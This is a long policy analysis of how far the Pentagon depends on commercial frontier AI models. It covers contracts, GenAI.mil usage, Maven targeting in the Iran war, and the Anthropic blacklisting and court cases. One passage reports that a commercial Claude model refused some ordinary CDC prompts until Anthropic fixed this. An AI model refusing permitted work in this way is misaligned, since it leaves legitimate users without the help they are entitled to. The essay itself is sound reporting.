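Even if OpenAI is right, the draft shows what the Pentagon wanted. Google's 2026 agreement suggests the same aim. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that the agreement includes language about the company's safety settings and filters at the government's request, and that the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI and xAI do too.

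Such adjustments affect how easily the Pentagon could replace a model. An intelligence unit that uses a version with fewer refusals could not switch to the public version. It could switch to another company's model if that company would also relax its safeguards. The Pentagon would then depend on at least one supplier being willing to do this, but not on OpenAI in particular.

### How easily could the Pentagon walk away?

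The Pentagon can leave the contracts far more easily than it can replace what the companies build under them. Anthropic agreed to develop prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data, which means training an existing model further on military material. A rival could fine-tune its own model on the same data, but military users would have to repeat their testing on the new model and learn its weaknesses.

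Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a predecessor of CDAO, told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the companies had handed over their weights. Anthropic said that it does not share its weights, and the other three companies did not answer. Without the weights, the Pentagon may pay for a model tailored to its data and be unable to maintain it after a dispute with the company.

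The Pentagon knows about this type of problem and issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programs in August 2025, a month after the July awards. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon wants the rights it needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives. Such rights would help most with software that a contractor writes for the military, and much less with a commercial model if the developer keeps the weights, because a legal right to repair the model is of little use without access to them.

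Sharing data can also make it harder for the Pentagon to drop a supplier. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that if a company fine-tunes a model on critical military data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers. The Pentagon would have to ensure that the company deleted or secured the tuned model before ending the relationship. This is more a security problem than a reason to keep using the model, but it could make officials reluctant to part with the company on bad terms.

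Embedded engineers probably create more dependence than any of the data does. They learn how a headquarters works and fix what breaks, and when they leave, they take much of that knowledge with them. Training military staff alongside them would reduce this dependence, and the contracts provide for company seminars and training.

Google's offer could tie the Pentagon to Google's chips and cloud services as well as its models. In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025) lists Google's AI chips, its Agentspace software and its data centers across the continental United States among the things the Pentagon "may" deploy. Software built around one company's chips and cloud services usually takes work to move to another provider. But the statement describes what the Pentagon could buy, and Kelly, as a Google executive, has an interest in making the list long.

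Several other features leave the Pentagon free to change suppliers. It signed with four competitors on almost identical terms, and it can run the same military tests on all their models and compare the results. It owns the test datasets, so it would keep them if it lost any supplier. The guaranteed sums are very small, and the agreements end in mid-2027. This basic structure is very well suited to avoiding vendor lock-in, although CDAO may simply have wanted to try everything.

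Cancelling a prototype agreement would not have removed the models already in use, however. When CDAO announced the July awards, staff could already reach commercial models through an Army system run by the company Ask Sage and through data platforms such as Maven Smart System. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified networks through Palantir, a data analytics company, and national security agencies used a custom version that ran on Amazon's cloud. The contracts therefore show only part of the Pentagon's dependence on any one AI company, because its strongest ties to that company may be through a contractor that builds the model into its own product.

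### Which side needs the money?

The companies do not need the contract money. In June 2025, Breaking Defense calculated that OpenAI's full $200 million ceiling was 2% of the company's claimed $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. Spread over the contract's two years, it would have been 1% a year. The share has since shrunk because the companies have grown quickly. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), counted $100 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026. Their ceilings total $400 million over two years, or $200 million a year, which is 0.2% of that revenue.

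Even 0.2% is too high, because it is based on the Pentagon paying up to the ceilings. OpenAI's and Anthropic's CDAO agreements began with about $4 million between them, which the two companies together take in roughly every 21 minutes at $100 billion a year.

Anthropic's experience in early 2026 fits these figures. While it was in open conflict with the Pentagon, its projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March, according to a Financial Times report that Poulson cites. This growth doesn't prove that the dispute did no harm, since revenue might have risen even faster without it. But a company that relied on defense money could not have kept growing like this during the conflict.

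Defense revenue is therefore a weak explanation for any lobbying against a halt. If frontier developers fought a freeze on training, they would be protecting a commercial business hundreds of times larger than these contracts. They would have the same motive without the Pentagon's money, so cancelling the contracts would not make them noticeably more willing to accept a freeze.

The contracts could still make the companies' lobbying more effective. They require the companies to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, which gives them regular contact with the officials whose objections would matter most in a debate over a halt. A company with staff at military headquarters can also argue more convincingly that national security depends on its work. The companies may value the current contracts mainly as a way to win bigger ones. OpenAI and xAI both used their awards to launch government businesses.

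Some defense companies have much more direct financial stakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reports that much of the Pentagon's spending on AI has gone to Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, neither of which is a frontier developer. Both would have good reason to resist a withdrawal of models their products use, but less reason to resist a freeze on training.

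The Pentagon could also afford to write off the money it has put into the contracts. The four ceilings together come to $400 million a year, about 0.04% of a defense budget of roughly $1 trillion. If the Pentagon depends on the contracts at all, it is for the work the models do.

AI models can be important to the military even if it pays little for them, because other customers and investors cover most of the cost of developing them. OpenAI raised $40 billion from investors in March 2025, fifty times the combined ceilings of the four contracts. Once a company has trained a model for the commercial market, it can offer the military a version for relatively little. The price then reflects the cost of serving one more customer rather than what the military would lose without the model.

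Discounts make price an even less reliable measure of use. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches for $1 (GSA, 2025). A month later, GSA announced that xAI would charge federal agencies $0.42 each for its Grok models. In September 2026, OpenAI offered governments free licenses, which normally cost $15 per user per month, and half off usage (*Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, 2026). Almost free access lets agencies try several models and drop the ones they dislike. It also lets a tool spread through an office before anyone has to justify its cost, and the companies may be counting on customers to stay when the discounts end.

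The Pentagon pays for almost none of commercial AI development, which also limits what it could do in a halt. If companies had to stop training stronger models, contracts of this size could not pay for a military replacement. The Pentagon would need an exemption and spending closer to the $46 billion it requested for data centers. Officials who wanted better models would therefore have a strong reason to defend commercial development as a whole.

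## How deeply are commercial models used in military work?

More than half of the Pentagon's roughly three million staff have used commercial AI models, mostly for office work on unclassified networks. Far fewer use them on classified networks, mainly inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that combines intelligence and supports targeting. The military would find Maven hard to give up. But much of its value seems to come from other kinds of AI, so losing frontier models would probably hurt less than losing Maven.

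### From one classified model to several

Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude there through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's data, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model".

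The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as the only model. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that some staff mistook the pop-up invitation for a cybersecurity test until posters and an email from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured them it was real. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok joined almost nine months later, on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon kept Claude off the platform.

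| Model | Available on GenAI.mil | Announced for classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Never | November 2024, through Palantir |
| Gemini | December 2025 | By May 2026 |
| Grok | August 2026 | February 2026 |
| ChatGPT | August 2026 | February 2026 |

News of xAI's agreement broke on February 23, and OpenAI's followed on February 27. Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement prohibits domestic mass surveillance and requires "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

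On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Only the first three had won 2025 prototype agreements. Reflection had not publicly released any model by July, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen it (Warren, 2026). If the Pentagon wanted Reflection for its models, it must have been counting on models the company had not yet finished or released, which is a small sign of interest in continued development.

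These agreements allow deployment but do not prove that it has happened. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, still said the Pentagon was "going to" put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks. But Michael said that Maven users had by then already tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster than its rivals. Some classified users evidently had the new models through Maven before the Pentagon offered them more generally.

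### How a commercial model gets onto a military network

Putting a commercial model on even an unclassified military network takes months. Staff may not enter sensitive government data into the public version of ChatGPT, so the Pentagon needs a separate copy in an isolated environment. A former defense official described the steps to Nextgov in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The Pentagon has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Work on the military version began in February 2026. An OpenAI official expected to deploy it in early July, but it went live nearly two months later.

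GenAI.mil's models have cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Level 7 covers more restricted data, as Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains. Breaking Defense (2026) calls clearance for secret and top-secret data "a much higher hurdle". Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, which had no connection to the internet, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

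The company that trains a model often does not host it. Microsoft hosted GPT-4, Amazon's cloud ran a version of Claude, and Maven's users reached Claude through Palantir's software. This probably explains why the May list includes three large cloud providers and NVIDIA, which mainly sells chips.

When a developer updates its public model, an isolated copy stays the same until someone brings in the new version and gets it approved. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, called the approvals needed to test and run software on military networks "clear bottlenecks". He said the full process, from the Pentagon's first call for proposals to permission to operate, "could be 18 months" (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). His office was trying out AI to speed up the approvals.

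Adapting a model to classified data is even harder. Mazol said the Pentagon cannot train a model on a classified dataset in a commercial data center, and gave this as a reason to fund the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon's proposed network of secure data centers. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol expects the government to own these centers and contractors to operate them.

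### What language models do inside Maven

Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to military users. CSIS describes how it supports an airstrike. The software displays data from many sources on one map; U.S. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite or drone images with yellow boxes. A user selects a target, compares the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

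None of those steps seems to need a language model. Palantir adds language models through AIP, which lets Maven's users ask questions about documents, set up assistants that draw on military information, and build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. Palantir's documentation lists generative AI as one of six basic capabilities, and a language model also supports another, which handles intelligence sharing with allies.

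The best evidence that Maven saves labor comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, so this comparison probably overstates the saving, but even a tenfold saving would make Maven hard to give up. Little of the saving can be due to Claude, because Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic only in November 2024.

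An anonymous official at the geospatial agency made the much stronger claim, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that language models had increased targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. If that is right and the two gains multiply, withdrawing every language model would cut targeting to a fifth of its current speed, which would still be ten times faster than before Maven. The estimate is hard to check, but it suggests that a withdrawal would be a serious setback without disabling the system.

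The Pentagon is becoming more dependent on Maven as a whole. Stanley said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems that staff used to analyze data. A commander who lost Maven might therefore have no earlier software to go back to. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, and that the Marine Corps expanded its licenses on October 1.

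Maven's funding is also becoming more permanent. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved program with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. He wrote that this would provide "stable funding", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The AI Arsenal lacks this kind of regular commitment. But stable funding for Maven benefits Palantir more directly than any frontier developer, since Palantir can supply Maven with different companies' models.

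### The war with Iran

The Pentagon credits Maven with a large role in the 2026 war with Iran. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS estimates this was ten times what was possible before the system existed. Stanley said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

The evidence about frontier models in particular comes from journalists. In March, Bloomberg (2026) reported that Maven had integrated Claude and was widely used in operations against Iran. The Intercept recounts a Wall Street Journal report from the same month that Central Command had used Claude for work that included "target identification", even though Hegseth had banned it. According to CSIS, reporters also found that the military had used Claude through an unspecified Palantir system in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

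These reports make it very likely that Claude contributed to targeting, but they don't show how much commanders relied on it. The public doesn't know how many targets Claude helped to identify, how often analysts rejected its suggestions, or how much slower the strikes would have been without it. An American airstrike on the first day of the war killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. So even a developer may not know how the military is using its model. In her July letter, Warren asked Hegseth whether AI plays any part in selecting targets and how the Pentagon checks the results. She wrote that the department had given Congress no meaningful details.

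The number of strikes is a poor measure of how much language models contributed. The geospatial official attributed a gain at least as large as the first day's tenfold increase to computer vision alone. Language models may still have sped up the analysis without raising the number of strikes, if the military could find targets faster than it could hit them. It struck about 340 targets a day on average over the 38 days, a third of the first day's total. Stanley said the war had revealed a need for better ways to plan operations around the stock of munitions, which faster targeting does not increase.

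The war also brought AI into logistics. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical staff worked beside operators at U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps during the fighting. Whether operators came to rely on the apps would depend on how many outlasted the war.

### Many users, but mostly for office work

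GenAI.mil has spread quickly. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had 80,000 AI users in December 2025. By the time he spoke, the platform had 1.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). By late September, 1.7 million people had used it, according to Mazol. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the figure in its title, citing a senior official. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the number of users in one week cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform. Mazol's number may have been out of date, or the officials may have counted different things.

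A count of users includes people who tried the platform once as well as those who depend on it. The Pentagon's May announcement credits 1.3 million users with "tens of millions of prompts" in five months, which is fewer than four prompts per user per week even if the total was close to 100 million. Some people had joined only recently, so the average for regular users must have been higher, but most people used the platform only occasionally. Mazol estimated in September that about half a million people use generative AI nearly every day to do their jobs. That is about one in six of the Pentagon's staff, and a better measure of habit than the total number of users.

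The number of agents on GenAI.mil is less impressive than it sounds, because many may be little more than saved instructions for filling in a form. In April, a senior official said staff had created 100,000 (DefenseScoop, 2026), and eight days later the Pentagon put the total at "hundreds of thousands" in its announcement. In AI research, an agent usually means a system that carries out long tasks on its own, but Google describes the agents on GenAI.mil as digital assistants that automate repetitive administrative tasks and that users can design without programming skills.

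In September, a US official told Vincent anonymously that GenAI.mil was still limited. It had no API access, so other software could not connect to its models, and the official could not use it inside an email inbox. The official said that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, although the platform had a tool for that and the Pentagon had been training sailors to use it in July. The official presumably meant agents that can act across several programs, which would be hard to build without API access. It is unclear whether GenAI.mil has since gained these features.

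Some of the use is also compulsory, and people who use a tool because they have to might not miss it much. In January, the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory platform for generative AI on sensitive unclassified data and told commands to switch to it by April 30, according to Military Times (2026). Another official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office.

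The Pentagon is closing some of its own alternatives to commercial models. DefenseScoop reports that the Air Force decided to retire its chatbot, NIPRGPT, in favor of GenAI.mil, while the Army kept some access to the models it already had. In June, the Department of War moved GAMECHANGER, an in-house tool for searching its policies, onto GenAI.mil. If the government withdrew all commercial models, staff could no longer fall back on NIPRGPT. They could probably still do most of the work by hand, since GenAI.mil is only a year old and officials intend it for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use the platform's models for combat.

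Since September, the armed forces have announced deeper uses outside GenAI.mil. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of AI agents, including network analysts. The Army also plans to have frontier models test the security of software that companies want to sell it (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Both are still plans, but under them AI would do work that trained specialists do now. If the Army then stopped training those specialists, withdrawing the models would be much harder.

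### New models within 30 days

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered CDAO to work with AI vendors so that the military gets their latest models within 30 days of public release. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued that day, he wrote that the department could not be using models that are "months or years old". He made the 30-day target "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. This is the clearest official evidence that the Pentagon wants models to keep improving, as well as access to the ones it already has.

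Hegseth's order is weaker evidence that the Pentagon needs models to keep improving. It requires the military to keep up with the public frontier, however fast that moves, so a freeze on training would not break the rule. The military would already have the newest released models. Michael similarly worried that relying on a single supplier might leave the Pentagon stuck with a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier", which could not happen if the frontier stood still everywhere. If only American companies stopped, foreign models could overtake the Pentagon's, and officials would have much more reason to object. According to Graham, Stanley has objected to calls for a slowdown because "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", which is an argument about rivals rather than the Pentagon's own reliance on AI.

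So far, the Pentagon has also coped with missing its target. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil about six months after work on the military version began, and Grok arrived eight months after its announcement. These were first deployments, and updates to an approved model may well be faster. To speed things up, Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

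A lack of computing power may limit the Pentagon more than the quality of its models does. "We don't have the capacity," Stanley said in September. He wanted the department to match the size of the model to each task to reduce running costs. Many of those tasks presumably do not need the strongest model. With more computing power, the Pentagon could extend existing models to more people and networks for years after a freeze.

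Other parts of Hegseth's strategy are more likely to create lasting dependence than the 30-day rule. He told the armed forces to redesign their procedures as if today's AI had existed when they first created them, and ordered a funding review for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI and autonomy. He also wants AI projects to be funded mainly on the basis of measured usage and impact, which gives managers a reason to increase usage. He did order program managers to buy systems whose components a third party can replace without the main contractor's help. This would make it easier to change suppliers, but it would not help a unit that had reorganized its work around AI and then lost access to every model.

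## What did the break with Anthropic show about replacing a supplier?

The Pentagon moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Claude to other companies' models in roughly six months, according to Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. It did this during a war, after a public fight with Anthropic, which had supplied its only classified frontier model. Relying on Claude did not stop the government from cutting Anthropic off. But every replacement was another frontier model, so if the government withdrew all such models at once, the Pentagon would have nothing similar to switch to.

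### A dispute about who sets the limits

Anthropic always attached conditions to military use of Claude. Its policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. The fullest public account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. She found that the bans did not trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then one of the 2025 prototype agreements.

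The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

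Anthropic's main reasons were practical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

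According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in either use Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Officials objected to a company having a say in military decisions. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use.

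Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may refuse the government's business, but that a mission-critical supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That worry is reasonable, since a commander can't stop a battle to renegotiate a contract. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

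A model can still refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its contractors to fix this. The Pentagon used a separate version made for national security work, and Lin found that government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

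The Pentagon also accepted limits from OpenAI that, as Sam Altman described them, sound much like Anthropic's. It reached its classified agreement with OpenAI on February 27, the day it broke with Anthropic. Amodei apparently thought the limits differed, since he dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. But if Parnell and Altman were right, the Pentagon gave up Claude over who would have the final say, not because it needed Claude for a mission that Anthropic had forbidden.

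### Compelling Anthropic or expelling it

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems and from its contractors' defense work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to meet defense needs, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans.

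The first of these threats treats Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treats it as essential. Lin later held this contradiction against the government. A government that could not do without a supplier would presumably compel it to keep working, so Hegseth's choice to expel Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon could do without Claude.

Hegseth could risk losing Anthropic because he had replacements lined up. The agreements with xAI and OpenAI for classified use became public in the same week as his ultimatum. Amodei publicly refused Hegseth's terms on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred everyone who does business with the military from commercial dealings with the company. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told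 its organizations to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, by about September 1.

The Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately. Trump told agencies to stop at once but allowed six months for those "like the Department of War", and he threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. By contrast, the Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The six months can be read as the administration's estimate of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude, and the administration was prepared to use the law to keep Claude available until then.

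Michael also kept negotiating. On March 2, he wrote the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close". The Pentagon evidently would still have taken Claude on the right terms. This might mean it expected trouble replacing the model, or only that Michael thought the designation had improved his bargaining position.

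### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Each side has won one case.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Law behind the designation | Defense procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
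| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation | April 8: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system, and Lin held that openly refusing a contract term is neither sabotage nor a reason to expect it. She also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, which the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in law.

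The Pentagon changed its argument during that case. Michael first declared that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and was left with only the claim that it could not trust the company.

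The Washington judges gave much more weight to the military's judgment. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8, they refused to suspend the designation during the case. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial loss for one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology" during a war. In September, two of the three judges upheld the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they found Hegseth's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

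Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who formed the majority, had already shown concern about unpredictable models at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and later dissented. Rao's description fits every frontier model, including the ones that replaced Claude. If unpredictability were the Pentagon's real concern, it should have used frontier models less, but it moved the work to other companies' models.

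Both cases may continue. The government planned to appeal Lin's ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and Morse expected the full court to take it up (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

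A settlement looked unlikely in the fall, though administration officials disagreed about Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in early September, after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put it in doubt.

The lawsuits are about how harshly the government may treat a supplier it has decided to drop, so the Pentagon does not have to take Claude back, whoever wins. Lin's March injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors. By the time Lin issued her main ruling, exactly six months after Trump's order, most of the work had probably already moved to other suppliers.

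The designation gave the Pentagon one practical advantage, because it reached every company that built on Claude at once. Cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would have left Claude in the products of Palantir and other contractors. The government argued in court that ordinary purchasing rules do not deal well enough with subcontractors. Lin was not persuaded, because such rules do restrict subcontractors and Michael's memo had never mentioned the problem. Still, a government that wants to remove a model quickly has to reach every company that builds on it.

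### How fast the Pentagon moved

On September 10, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that all the work in Maven and other Palantir software had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of September. Vincent, who reported his remarks, writes that Claude had been deeply intertwined with the systems of the military and its major vendors before the break.

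Six months is fast for the Pentagon, where bringing in new software can take 18 months. Palantir's software probably helped, because it sits between the user and the model and so let engineers replace Claude without rebuilding Maven. It probably also helped that other developers' models had already been through some of the security work, and that the existing copies of Claude kept running in the meantime, so military users were never without a model.

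The Pentagon still missed its own deadline. Nine days after the 180 days ran out, the removal was 90% complete, and Michael's new date was about a month after the original deadline. Lin's injunction may have slowed the removal, although it did not forbid the Pentagon to change suppliers. It is also unclear whether the 90% refers to systems, users or the volume of work, and the remaining tenth could easily contain the hardest cases. Maven, the best-known military use of Claude, was apparently among the easier ones.

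Michael is not a neutral witness. He negotiated with Amodei, wrote the memo that justified the designation and defended it in court, so a painful migration would have reflected badly on him. He also claimed early on, under oath in a lawsuit, that Anthropic could shut off Claude during an operation, and later stopped making that claim, which is another reason for caution. His claims about quality are less reliable than the 90% figure, which is probably close because many people inside the Pentagon would know if it were badly wrong.

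### What the Pentagon lost

Michael said the move had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. This is a second-hand account of people's impressions, and the comparison was probably unfair to Claude. The Pentagon had little reason to update a model it was removing, so users were likely comparing new releases from OpenAI with a version of Claude that was at least six months old. Their preference would show that they were satisfied with the replacements, but not that the replacements matched Anthropic's best model.

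The anonymous official's complaint about GenAI.mil is no better evidence of what the Pentagon lost, because that platform never carried Claude. A useful comparison would require testing the old and new models on the same military tasks and the same network. The Pentagon could do this with its own test datasets, but it has an obvious reason not to publish a result that favors Anthropic.

There is no public figure for the cost of the migration. The Pentagon had paid little under its own contract with Anthropic, so most of the expense must have been in labor, testing and new approvals. Contractors paid some of it. Trade associations representing technology companies told Lin that the government's actions had led to terminated contracts and disrupted work, and that members had to reengineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. The associations were supporting Anthropic, and part of the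 disruption came from Hegseth's sweeping order, which left companies unsure what they were allowed to do. Replacing a model under clear rules would presumably cost less.

The experience of civilian agencies also suggests that replacing Claude was manageable. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" only after Trump's order, so at least one large department had apparently not planned for losing Claude.

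The strongest sign that the government lost something was its interest in Anthropic's next model. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, the company announced that it would make its new Mythos model available for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin cites news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing to let agencies use Mythos and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was adopting Anthropic's newest model while the rest of the department was removing its older ones.

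This complicates the idea that Anthropic was easy to replace, because how easily the government can drop a developer may depend on how far ahead that developer is at the time. The government needed about six months to replace Anthropic for work that several companies' models could do. But when Anthropic offered Mythos, which officials thought was unusually good at something they cared about, they were back in talks within weeks. Their interest in Mythos is also the only evidence from the dispute that they wanted better models badly enough to put up with a supplier they had denounced.

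### Several suppliers, one kind of product

Whatever the merits of the dispute, Michael now wants several models available because the leading company can change every month. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies in May make it easier to drop any one model and give each developer less power to insist on conditions. Hegseth's clause on lawful use is meant to keep such conditions out of the contracts.

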